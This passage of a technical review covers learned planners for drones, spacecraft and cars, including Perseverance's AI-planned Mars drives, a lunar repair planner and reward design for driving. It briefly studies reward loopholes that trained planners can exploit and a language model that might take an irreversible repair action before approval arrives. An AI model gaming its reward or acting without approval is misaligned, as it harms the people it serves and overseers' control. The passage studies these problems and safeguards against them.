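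That second stage uses a variant of GRPO that gives extra weight to rare good results. Suppose four attempts at a landing score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The average is 0.55, so ordinary GRPO makes the fourth attempt more likely, and the third slightly more likely. The variant splits each part of the score scale equally among the attempts that reached it. All four share the first 0.2, three share the next 0.2, two share the next 0.2, and the best attempt gets the last 0.4. Their new scores are about 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.62. Only the best attempt is above the new average of 0.25, so it is the only one that training makes more likely. The final success rate was just one point higher than with ordinary GRPO, but the model passed 90% after about 40 training updates, compared with 80 for ordinary GRPO.

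FlowVLA also runs on a computer on the ground, and the software has to allow for the delay between the picture and the command. If the delay is 0.4 seconds and the waypoints are 0.2 seconds apart, the software skips the first two waypoints because the drone has already flown past them. Yang and colleagues show several successful real flights but give no success rate, and the outdoor examples used a different model.

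All 273 simulated tests took place in the same virtual campus as the simulated training flights. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fly as Instructed*, tested what appears to be the same model, under the name FlowUAV, on 521 simulated tasks of their own, and it reached the goal in 22.8% of them. Their own rival model scored 83.7%, and the tasks included obstacle courses and multi-stage instructions, which go beyond what FlowVLA had practised. Even so, the drop from 93% to 23% is a good reason not to rely on a score from a single familiar scene.

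The rival model carried out 80.6% of single instructions, but when Zhou and colleagues gave it two wordings of the same instruction, it succeeded with both only 38.2% of the time. If each wording had worked 80.6% of the time, both would have worked in at least 61% of the pairs, so the rewording itself must have lowered the success rate. The model's real-world tests consisted of six flights, one for each of six tasks.

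*WorldFly* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a world-action model for flying between tall buildings, where the view changes completely at each corner. Half of the network predicts the next four camera frames and the other half predicts the next four moves. Each half uses information from the other. Each move is one of ten options, such as "forward 3 metres" or "turn left 30 degrees". The model was trained on around 4,000 flights that a route-finding algorithm plotted through virtual streets.

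WorldFly succeeded in 87% of tests at intersections it had seen in training and 31% at new ones. OpenFly, an earlier model, succeeded in 72% and 16%. Predicting the future view therefore seems to help, but WorldFly still did much worse at new intersections. WorldFly is also slow. Each step took 7.81 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 78 metres in that time. Zheng and colleagues tested WorldFly only in simulation.

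| | OpenFlyV2 | AutoFly | UAV-Flow++ | WorldFly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 12 waypoints | Three speeds | Ten positions and headings | Moves from a list of ten |
| Training | Simulated flights, then RL | Simulated and real flights | Simulated and real flights, then RL | Simulated flights |
| Where it runs | On the drone | Ground computer | Ground computer | Data-centre processor |
| Success in simulation | 63% in familiar places, 51% in new ones | 48% | 93% | 87% at familiar intersections, 31% at new ones |
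| What counts as success in simulation | Within 25 m, no collision | Within 5 m, facing the target | Meets the rules for each manoeuvre | Within 12 m |
| Success in real flights | 53% | 60% indoors, 55% outdoors | Examples only | None flown |

The success rates aren't a ranking, because the tasks and the definitions of success are so different.

### Racing drones

Reinforcement learning has done far better on a much narrower task, drone racing. In 2022 a drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level human pilots head-to-head, and its makers published the result in 2023. Swift's network controlled total thrust and rate of rotation, as a human pilot does. The drone flew indoors at up to about 22 metres per second, but its developers had used a motion-capture system in the arena to correct for errors in its vision.

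Later teams tried to do without that help. *On Your Own* (October 2025) reports a drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The drone still used a stereo camera.

The organisers of an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi gave the AI teams identical single-camera drones and banned outside positioning aids. The Delft team's MonoRace drone won, knocking out three human world champions. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds. The results published by Bahnam and colleagues show no finishing time for either the drone or its human opponent in the final. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry, which had separate modules for vision, planning and control. That drone's top speed was 43 km/h in the main time trial for AI teams, less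 than half of MonoRace's.

In October 2026, DeGeurin reported in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that an autonomous drone had won a major race, ahead of three former human world champions. An American contest drew thousands of teams, according to Brejlová in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. It too gave every team the same drone, with one camera and no GPS or lidar.

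A small learned controller can fly these drones even in rough physical conditions. On MonoRace's fastest lap, the forces on the drone sometimes differed by more than 30% from what the team's model of the drone predicted, but the drone still finished. The team had randomly varied the simulated drone's properties during training to prepare for this. MonoRace could also track its position when half of its camera images were corrupted.

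But the racing network can't be told to fly anywhere except through the gates. It has roughly ten thousand parameters, compared with OpenFlyV2's billion. It had no means of avoiding other drones, and came third when four drones raced at once. The team's most reliable network completed 88% of its 43 flights, which is excellent for racing, where a crash breaks a few propellers. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to development work or hardware.

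### PEACE: choosing from a list

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) takes the opposite approach to OpenFlyV2 by having a general-purpose language model plan the whole mission once, before the drone carries it out. The model can use only the actions on a fixed list. It receives the operator's request, the drone's state, and a list of the objects the vision software has found and their positions. For example, a request to take off to five metres and then move forward three metres becomes the commands takeoff(5) and forward(3). Ordinary software carries out the commands in order and returns to the language model only if one fails.

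Before each movement, a separate program checks the command against an altitude range and a boundary around the take-off point. It changes an altitude outside the range to the nearest permitted one. If a command would take the drone past the boundary, the program cancels it and requests a new plan.

The main advantage of building plans from a list of actions is that people can inspect the system. After an accident, an investigator can read the plan, the result of each command and the drone's final position. OpenFlyV2 would leave only pictures and waypoints, much as *EponaX* does in a car. Engineers can also review the list before any flight and test each action separately.

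However, a permitted action can still be unsafe. The checking program accounts for altitude and the boundary, but not for trees or power lines. If nothing else on the drone avoids obstacles, a permitted command to fly forward could take it into a wall.

PEACE is also much slower to react than OpenFlyV2. OpenFlyV2 uses a new image ten times a second, whereas PEACE's planner works from the scene as it was when the mission began. If the operator asks the drone to fly to a parked car and the car drives off, the drone will still go to the empty space. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the mission logs to train a small vision-language-action model that could handle moving scenes alongside the planner.

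They tried 108 requests in a simulator but published no success rates. Requests with explicit distances or coordinates gave the most reliable plans. Requests that involved finding an object depended on the vision software, and in long missions an unnoticed failure could ruin every later step. Commands that arrived when the drone was in the wrong mode also caused problems. A classical planner would avoid some of these problems by checking each action's preconditions.

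### Inspection, delivery and search

Most civil drone work doesn't need an action model. Liu and colleagues note that drones have already flown fast, and in swarms, through natural surroundings using fully onboard systems that avoid obstacles but don't understand language. Given a list of waypoints, such a system can do a lot. An action model is useful when the operator can describe the goal but can't give its coordinates, or when the right route depends on what the drone sees on the way.

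**Inspection** of a known bridge or power line is best done with waypoints. An operator can record the route once and repeat it every year, so that engineers can compare pictures taken from the same places. After an earthquake there may be no usable map, and an instruction such as "go to the collapsed building behind the clock tower" would save time. OpenFlyV2 could also answer questions about the building when it got there. It shouldn't be used to judge how close to fly, though, because its distance estimates were wrong by 27% on average and a simple rangefinder is much better.

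The case for action models is weakest in **delivery**. The address supplies the coordinates, and the operator can plan a route around restricted airspace in advance. The difficult part is the last few metres, where the drone has to find a clear spot. A detector for people, animals and wires, with a rule against descending near them, would handle most of this. An action model could also pick the wrong building, one of OpenFlyV2's two main failures, and deliver to the wrong house.

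Action models could help with only part of a **search**. To cover a hillside, a drone should fly back and forth in parallel lines while a detector scans for people, and waypoints work well for that. AutoFly would be a poor replacement, because Sun and colleagues found that it performs poorly when the target isn't already in view. An action model could help once the detector finds something, for example by flying round a stand of trees to get a better look. An operator could accept a success rate of about half in that role if someone was watching and could take over, since most failures would use up only a few minutes of battery.

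## Which space missions could use a learned planner?

A person watching a drone can take over within seconds, but signal delay makes that impossible for a rover on Mars. Spacecraft therefore have more to gain from planning for themselves than cars or drones do. Most spacecraft still follow commands that people prepared on Earth, and space missions have so far used learned models only in minor roles.

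### Why spacecraft need autonomy and rarely get it

Autonomy is useful for reasons besides distance. A satellite in low orbit can communicate with a ground station only while it passes overhead. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that the longest pass for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite, lasts about 12 minutes. Some events, such as a dust devil crossing a rover's view, end before anyone on Earth can react. Autonomy could also save labour. According to Chapin and colleagues, a skilled operator needs hours to days to prepare and check a single task for the robotic arms of a US satellite-repair craft.

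The first obstacle is radiation, which corrupts memory and damages chips. Designers choose processors that can withstand it, but these are much slower than the ones in cars. InnoCube's attitude-control computer runs at 40 MHz and has 256 kilobytes of memory. A planner with two billion parameters, like *EponaX*, would need roughly 8,000 times as much memory even at one byte per parameter.

Engineers can send new software after launch, but they can almost never replace a broken part, and a large spacecraft can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Chapin and colleagues give this as a reason older control methods are still used. Engineers can analyse those methods mathematically before launch, but nobody can yet do this for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

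Training examples are scarce too. Only a few rovers have driven on Mars, and many probes go somewhere no spacecraft has been. Developers therefore rely on simulation, which works better for spacecraft than for most machines. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers know a spacecraft's motion far more precisely than a ground robot's.

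This also weakens the case for learning, because an ordinary optimiser can use the same equations. A learned model is more useful for tasks that nobody has equations for, such as judging terrain from a picture or working out what an operator wants.

### Remote Agent, 1999

NASA used software to plan a spacecraft's actions long before a suitable learned model existed. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Engineers gave Remote Agent goals instead of a timed list of commands, and it worked out the commands from handwritten models.

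*Autonomy Practices* (Williams, 2012) describes the system's four parts. A mission manager supplied the goals, a planner turned them into a schedule, and an executive carried it out. A diagnosis program compared the sensor readings with the models' predictions.

Williams gives a camera as an example of such a model. The camera draws normal power when it is on and none when it is off. Suppose the spacecraft sends the "off" command but power keeps flowing. The reading contradicts the assumption that the camera responded correctly, so the program searches for a likely set of faults that would remove the contradiction, and diagnoses the camera as stuck on. The method also allows for an "unknown" fault, so it can identify a part as faulty without a description of how that part failed.

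In its first test, on 17 and 18 May, Remote Agent navigated by camera, fired the ion engine and diagnosed a stuck camera. The stuck camera's power use exceeded the current plan's limits, so the program abandoned that plan and made another. On 21 May it reset a faulty device, classified a failed switch sensor as harmless, and switched to another way of thrusting when a thruster stuck closed. Engineers had staged these faults, so the tests covered problems they had anticipated.

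An engineer could trace each of these decisions to a line in a model. But people have to write the models, which is practical for parts with a few known states, such as valves and cameras, and much harder for a field of rocks and sand.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

For 28 years, people at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) planned rover routes by studying pictures of the ground and placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the team gave part of this job to Claude for the two drives in December 2025.

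Claude, running on Earth, received slope data from elevation maps as well as overhead pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars. The engineers also gave it what they had learned from years of driving the rover. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and planned a continuous path between them.

The engineers then ran the resulting drive commands through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover. It modelled more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a rover reports about itself. This let them confirm that the commands suited the rover's flight software, predict its position, and look for hazards.

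People also reviewed the route and made small changes. In one example from Anthropic, pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand is a serious hazard, and the Spirit rover got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

Human drivers planned the first part of the 10 December drive using the rover's pictures, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*. JPL therefore overstated Claude's role when it announced that Claude created a route "without the input of human route planners".

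The rover's own navigation software still steered around obstacles between the waypoints, but it could choose paths only inside marked areas called keep-in zones.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, and the second drive took two and a half hours. The two drives make up about 1% of the 45 kilometres the rover had covered by 11 October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

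The two drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can draft a usable route for experts to correct. They provide little evidence of how often it would draft a dangerous one, because a model with a high failure rate could still succeed twice. The simulation couldn't establish that rate either, because its accuracy depends on the accuracy of its map. In the one correction Anthropic describes, the drivers relied on extra pictures.

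The JPL engineers estimate that Claude would halve the time spent planning routes. This seems plausible, but the time saved depends on how carefully people keep checking the routes once most of them turn out to be fine.

### From an instruction to a safe path in orbit

A spacecraft close to another satellite can't stop and wait as a rover can, and a bad path can end in a collision. Two projects at Stanford University therefore use a learned model to propose what to do and an optimiser to calculate the final path.

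The first is SAGES, which Takubo and colleagues built. An operator might tell it to spend one orbit closing to 35 metres from another satellite and then hold position. SAGES handles the instruction in four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads those numbers along with the spacecraft's current state and its constraints. It predicts the next thruster firing.
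3. Ordinary equations of motion give the position and speed that would result. The transformer uses these to predict the next firing, and the process repeats until there is a complete draft path.
4. An optimiser changes the draft so that it satisfies every limit, while keeping it as close as possible to the original.

The optimiser uses sequential convex programming, which solves a difficult problem by solving a series of simpler approximations to it. It minimises J + λ Σ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖², where J is an ordinary objective such as fuel use, xₖ is the corrected state at step k, x̂ₖ is the draft state at that step, and λ sets how heavily to penalise departures from the draft.

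Suppose the draft comes 2 metres too close to the other satellite at one step. Moving that point by 2 metres adds a penalty of 4λ, while moving it by 20 metres adds 400λ, so the optimiser tends to make the smaller correction. If it minimised only fuel, it might choose a path that used less fuel but ignored the instruction. If the draft conflicts with a safety limit, the optimiser must satisfy the limit.

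Takubo and colleagues trained the transformer on six types of behaviour for each test setting. For each type, an optimiser generated many example paths, GPT-4o wrote many possible instructions, and the researchers randomly paired the paths with the instructions. A separate monitor rejects instructions that are too unlike the training examples.

One test simulated a spacecraft starting about 120 metres from its target. It had to circle the target, fly past it or hold nearby, on a path that would stay clear even if its thrusters failed. The other test used a robot that floats on a nearly frictionless granite table and moves with eight jets of carbon dioxide. It had to pass an obstacle on the left, on the right or through the centre, either quickly (within 30 seconds) or slowly (in 35 to 40 seconds).

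SAGES followed the instruction more than 90% of the time across the two settings. A path that doesn't follow the instruction can still be safe, much as OpenFlyV2 could fly steadily to the wrong building. The safety guarantee holds only if the optimiser finds a solution and the spacecraft has the correct position of the other satellite, and it covers only the limits that engineers wrote down.

#### Choosing a plan from priorities

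SAGES needs an instruction that describes the manoeuvre. In *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models* (Takubo and D'Amico, 2026), the operator instead ranks four priorities: fuel, time, observation quality and safety margin.

A language model with seven billion parameters takes the ranking and the situation as input. It writes a one-sentence reason, sets the total time, and chooses a sequence of behaviours, such as moving into a circling orbit and then withdrawing. A smaller network converts each behaviour into a waypoint and a travel time. The optimiser then finds the lowest-fuel path through those waypoints that keeps the spacecraft at a safe distance, even if it suddenly loses control. An operator can change the behaviours or the waypoints before the optimiser runs.

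To train the language model, Takubo and D'Amico used the optimiser to compute four candidate plans for each situation. Another language model compared the results, picked the plan that best fitted the priorities and wrote down why. The trained model has to make the same choice without seeing the results.

The system was tested on 500 simulated situations, with each learned part replaced in turn by a random choice from the permitted options. The last column shows how often the path beat three alternatives on both of the operator's top two priorities.

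| Behaviours | Waypoints | Optimiser found a path | Best on both priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 75.2% | 7.4% |
| Random | Learned | 91.6% | 13.0% |
| Learned | Random | 65.2% | 3.6% |
| Learned | Learned | 90.2% | 18.0% |

The waypoint network clearly helps the optimiser, but the language model contributes much less. With learned waypoints, the model's choices were best on both priorities in 18% of situations, compared with 13% for behaviours picked at random. Random selection is a weak baseline, and Takubo and D'Amico didn't compare the model with an experienced mission designer. The optimiser also found no path in about one situation in ten, so a real spacecraft would need a safe fallback.

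The learned behaviours were always permissible, which suggests that the model had learned the rules, but it was less good at choosing the best of the permitted behaviours. This system was tested only in simulation, whereas SAGES has controlled a robot on a table.

### A planner for a lunar base

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for robots that would maintain a lunar base between crew visits. The planner addresses problems such as whether a stored spare part works, which an optimiser can't determine even though it can enforce a minimum distance.

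In the main example, a power unit has tripped and trips again after a reset. A module inside it has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory doesn't work either. A neighbouring unit has good modules, but it is live, and pulling one out would permanently damage the connector. The robot needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

Under existing procedures, the robot would try the reset a few times and then wait. A language model could generate a new repair, but it might also pull the module as if approval were on its way. Huang and colleagues treat the language model as untrusted and sort its proposed actions into two groups.

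The robot may act on an assumption if the action is reversible, because a mistake would only waste time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition. The software records each fact as true, false or undecided, and neither the inventory nor the language model can change an entry. The only evidence it accepts is trusted information from before the mission and the robot's own measurements. When facts are still undecided, the software looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle them. It also accounts for deadlines. If Earth sets in 20 minutes and a reply takes five, the robot must send its question within 15 minutes.

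The robot can therefore request approval and remove the failed module while it waits, since the tripped unit has no power. If controllers on Earth refuse, the good module is still in place.

This rule led to no hazardous actions in 21,000 randomised simulations with accurate measurements, or in 58 runs of the full system. A rule that acted on every assumption caused a hazardous action in 7% of the same simulations. A third rule, which checked everything before every action, typically took 1.5 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times for the new rule. The new system completed 20 of 21 runs with unexpected faults, while procedures written in advance completed none.

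Huang and colleagues proved that the rule prevents any irreversible action whose preconditions are false, whatever the language model proposes. The proof assumes that the measurements are accurate and the list of preconditions is correct. If the engineers forget to list that a unit must cool down before the robot touches it, the software won't check the unit's temperature. The engineers must still specify the preconditions correctly, as the people who wrote Remote Agent's models did, but they no longer have to foresee every repair.

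### Learned controllers that have flown

Most research on learned spacecraft control has not been tested in space. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and grouped them by test method. Of these, 189 (93%) fell into categories made up mainly of simulations, and 11 used ground hardware or flight software. Only three reported a learned policy controlling hardware in orbit, and two of those described the same experiment.

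Lu and colleagues don't count OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite that sometimes appears in lists of such tests. Its operators tried out the software that would have connected a learned policy to the satellite's controls, but they never ran the policy in orbit, and the closed-loop tests took place only on Earth.

The two real cases are Astrobee, on the space station, and InnoCube.

Astrobee's test had eight manoeuvres, including turns of 20 degrees, moves of half a metre and the two docking attempts. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot misjudged its position on the first docking attempt, which failed, but they couldn't establish the cause. The learned policy was less accurate than NASA's ordinary controller in simulation, and the results on a granite table and in orbit were similar. The policy's advantage was that the team could train a new behaviour in minutes to hours.

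InnoCube tested a policy on a smaller task, turning the satellite to a chosen direction and keeping it there. The policy controlled three reaction wheels, spinning discs that turn a satellite the opposite way when they speed up. Its network had three layers of 64 neurons, like the one on the Delft team's racing drone. Once a second it took in 39 numbers, including the pointing error and the wheel speeds, and output a torque for each wheel. Each calculation took 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40 MHz processor, so a small network can run on a very slow computer.

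Djebko and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% about each axis. The policy first controlled the satellite on 30 October 2025, and the pointing error settled below one degree on every axis after 114 seconds.

On 17 December, a version with further training made seven turns in a row from a stored list of commands. It settled within one degree each time, in 44 to 96 seconds. The satellite's ordinary controller did so in three of seven attempts.

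The comparison somewhat favors the learned policy, because engineers had tuned the ordinary controller by hand for a mission that needed a pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees, and hadn't tried to get the best performance from it. InnoCube also measured its direction by adding up gyroscope readings, with no star camera to check the result. The test therefore shows how well the policy reduced the measured error, which may differ from the true error.

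The policy also coped with faults missing from its training, which is more impressive. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and their speed readings could jump suddenly. The policy settled more slowly in some of these cases but regained control. A separate program would have switched the policy off if the satellite had spun too fast. InnoCube's safe state is unusually easy to maintain, because its solar panels collect enough power even while the satellite tumbles.

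The December test is also one of the few cases of unsupervised operation in this field, although it lasted only 15 minutes. For the Mars drives, people supervised the plan but couldn't step in while the rover was moving.

### Ranking the candidates

The order below weighs how far anyone has tested a learned model against what a bad decision would cost.

| Rank | Use | Most advanced test of a learned model | Cost of a bad decision |
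|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rover routes | Two drives on Mars, planned on Earth and corrected by people | Possibly the rover, but people can check first |
| 2 | Observation scheduling | Simulation | Usually a missed observation |
| 3 | Attitude control | Seven turns in a row in orbit (Djebko and colleagues) | Lost pointing, or worse if the craft can't generate power |
| 4 | Rendezvous | A robot on a granite table (Takubo and colleagues) | Two spacecraft, and debris that threatens others |
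| 5 | Deep-space operations | No flight test | Often the whole mission |

**Rover routes** are the first candidate for a learned planner because planning them on Earth avoids most of the obstacles to using one. The model can run on any computer, and experts can reject its routes. Moving the model onto the rover would lose both advantages, so the December drives are weak evidence for doing that.

Attitude control has a better flight record than **observation scheduling**, but scheduling is the more promising use because a poor schedule usually wastes only some time, and a simple limit on power use can prevent more serious harm. Perseverance already has scheduling software, the On Board Planner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) credits it with reducing wasted time and energy. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another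 planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that it has raised scientific productivity by more than 10% since its delivery in late 2023. The planner follows priorities and constraints that people set, and a learned scheduler would have to outperform it.

Learning is less useful for **attitude control**, because ordinary controllers work well when engineers know the spacecraft's mass and the state of its wheels. A learned policy could help after a wheel fails, or when a robot grabs an object of unknown weight. Lu and colleagues found many studies of such faults, but nearly all were simulations.

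The sensible role for a learned model in **rendezvous** is to interpret the operator's wishes while an optimiser enforces the distances, as in SAGES. Astrobee docked under a learned policy, but it did so inside the space station, where a human operator could order a second attempt, which may not be possible for two satellites in orbit.

**Deep-space operations** need autonomy most, but they are also where there is the least evidence for using a learned planner. Remote Agent managed a probe for a few days using hand-written models. The method that Huang and colleagues propose could extend this to faults that nobody foresaw, but it refers the most dangerous actions to operators on Earth, whose answer takes hours to reach the outer solar system. A robot on the Moon can wait for a reply, but a probe that has to fire its engine to enter orbit around a planet has only one chance and will fly past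 if it waits.

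## How is a complex objective specified, and what might a planner learn instead?

Engineers can specify the goal of a probe entering orbit as a speed, a direction and a time. The goal of a taxi ride is harder to specify, because developers have to turn a mix of limits, rules and trade-offs into something a planner can train on. They may get it wrong, and even if they get it right, the planner may learn something else that happened to fit the training data.

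### A reward that pays for risk

Take the car behind the delivery van again, with the cyclist approaching. A simple reward for the next ten seconds might be

R = d − 5b − 500c

where d is the distance travelled in metres, b is the number of times the car brakes hard, and c is 1 if it hits someone and 0 if it doesn't. The weights look cautious, since a collision costs a hundred times as much as a hard stop. Suppose the car can either brake and wait, or pull out with a 5% chance of hitting the cyclist.

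| | Wait | Pull out |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 20 m: +20 | 80 m: +80 |
| Hard braking | Once: −5 | None: 0 |
| Collision | No risk: 0 | 5% of 500: −25 |
| Expected score | 15 | 55 |

Training on this reward would teach the car to pull out. Pulling out scores higher than waiting until the risk p reaches 13%, where 80 − 500p equals 15. If the designer raises the penalty to 5,000, the car waits at a 5% risk but still pulls out at 1%.

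The underlying problem is how the score weighs distance against collisions. If a car gains one point per metre and loses 500 per collision, it makes up for a collision in half a kilometre, so a planner that crashed once every kilometre would outscore one that stayed parked. For driving to outscore parking only when crashes are rarer than one per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be a billion points. But then even a one-in-ten-million risk of collision would lower the expected score by 100 points, more than the 65 points the car gains by overtaking, so it would wait behind the van until the driver came back. A penalty that large also makes training erratic, because a handful of simulated crashes outweighs everything else in the score.

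Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of calculation on reward functions from published research, as part of eight sanity checks. One check tested whether a reward function ranked a completed trip, a car that never sets off and a crash partway in the order that people would. Another found the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. None of the nine reward functions that allowed this calculation required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

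Knox and colleagues also checked for loopholes, for things the reward left out and for things it counted twice. They looked for "shaping", where the designer rewards a style of driving, such as keeping near the centre of the lane, as well as the result. Shaping can give a worse drive a higher score. Finally, they checked whether the designers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove as they wanted, and whether the designers had published enough for others to judge the reward. They found flaws in nearly all the rewards they examined.

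Those were research systems, and a flawed reward doesn't always produce bad driving, since training may never produce the behaviour that exploits it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the cost functions in conventional planners have the same limitations as the reward functions in reinforcement learning. Developers now often use a benchmark's own score as the reward, according to the survey of post-training by Yang and colleagues. Such scores combine collisions, progress and comfort by a fixed formula, and often don't capture whether a lane change looks natural or the car gives way at the right moment.

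### Copying human drivers

With imitation, designers don't have to specify how to trade safety against progress, because the recorded drivers have already balanced the two. But the recordings contain only what the drivers did, not why. A model can therefore learn to rely on something that accompanies an action instead of its cause, which researchers call causal confusion.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can predict the recorded braking very well by watching the light. But when the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

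They also cite another team that trained two identical networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, giving only one of them the car's recent path. That network was better at predicting what human drivers did in recordings it hadn't seen. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though these varied a lot between runs. Drivers usually carry on with what they were just doing, so the recent path offers the same kind of shortcut as the current speed. KE:SAI withheld the current speed at first for that reason.

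To fix this, de Haan and colleagues propose testing the possible causes. If each of n features in a scene may or may not affect the driver's decision, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten features. They trained one network to represent all the combinations, then narrowed these down by letting the network act, or by asking an expert about situations where the combinations led to different actions. This worked in simple games. A car would have to do its experiments in a simulator, since most of the wrong combinations would make it drive badly.

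No general fix has been found since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several variants of the problem, including the "inertia problem", in which a model learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Most variants have needed their own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another variant. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to network designs that give the planner direct access to the car's own speed, and separates that information from the scene. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) instead trains the planner partly on what the car perceives, to reduce its dependence on recorded trajectories. That planner beat earlier ones in a difficult closed-loop simulator, but its success rate was only 49%.

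Written reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, fine-tuned vision-language models on accident videos, with and without a step in which the model described what would have prevented the accident. Adding that step raised one model's accuracy from 22% to 46% in cases where the car should have stopped, but lowered it from 59% to 45% where the car should have kept its speed, so the model had mostly become more cautious. When Oh and Lee hid objects in the videos, the models changed their decisions about as often whichever object was missing, whereas people changed theirs only if the hidden object had caused the accident.

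### Ranking the rules

Designers can also rank objectives instead of adding them up. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function r(x) that measures how badly an outcome x breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. For collisions, r(x) could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a slower crash still counts as better than a faster one. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

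In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, but it can swerve across a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. If there is an oncoming car in the other lane, both choices end in a crash. A rulebook can then give priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, in which case the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set these priorities after public debate.

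A strict order that put avoiding even the smallest collision risk above any amount of progress would stop the vehicle from driving at all, because all driving carries some risk. The designer therefore has to choose a level of risk to treat as zero, and so still has to decide how much risk a journey is worth.

Strict ranking is also slow to compute, because the planner has to solve a separate problem for each level every time it replans. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the planner ranks safety first, then regulation, comfort and efficiency, but handles all four in a single problem. A violation of size s adds a penalty of ρs², where the weight ρ is far larger for the higher levels. This is a weighted sum again, so a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh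 a breach of safety. Squaring also makes the penalty for small breaches very light, because a breach a tenth of the size adds only a hundredth of the penalty.

The planner looks three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. In 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it complied with the safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the human drivers had. It did worse on some rules, including the speed limit, where its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower. Its main advantage is that it records which rules it relaxed at each step and by how much, so an engineer can look up the trade-off behind a bad decision. Learned planners rarely offer this. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), their training objectives don't explicitly include traffic rules, and developers often add compliance afterwards by filtering the trajectories.

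Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested how well a ranking of rules matches human judgement in *ScenicRules*. They wrote 19 rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, and sorted them into groups so that people would only have to rank the groups. Their ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories 81% of the time, nearly as often as individual people typically agreed with the majority (about 84%).

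Some of the disagreements came from the ranking itself. In one scene, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the ranking, swerving to give them more room was the better choice, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. The best order for that scene put predictability above clearance. When Chang and colleagues adjusted the order for each scene, agreement rose to 86%. But a car would have to recognise which order applies, and somebody would have to program or train it to do that.

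The exact wording of a rule matters too. Chang and colleagues first required the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When they required only its centre to be there, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to explain why. Developers can collect such answers and fit a score R to them. The usual assumption is that people choose trajectory A over B with probability

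P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

so a lead of two points means that 88% of people would choose A. The planner then trains on the fitted score. Many driving projects skip the score and adjust the planner directly, so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred trajectory of each pair.

Causal confusion is the main weakness here as well, because people say which trajectory they prefer but not why. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after large numbers of comparisons. If people always choose trajectories that give a cyclist more room, and those trajectories also happen to be slower, the learned reward may favor slowness. The car may then drive too slowly even on an empty road.

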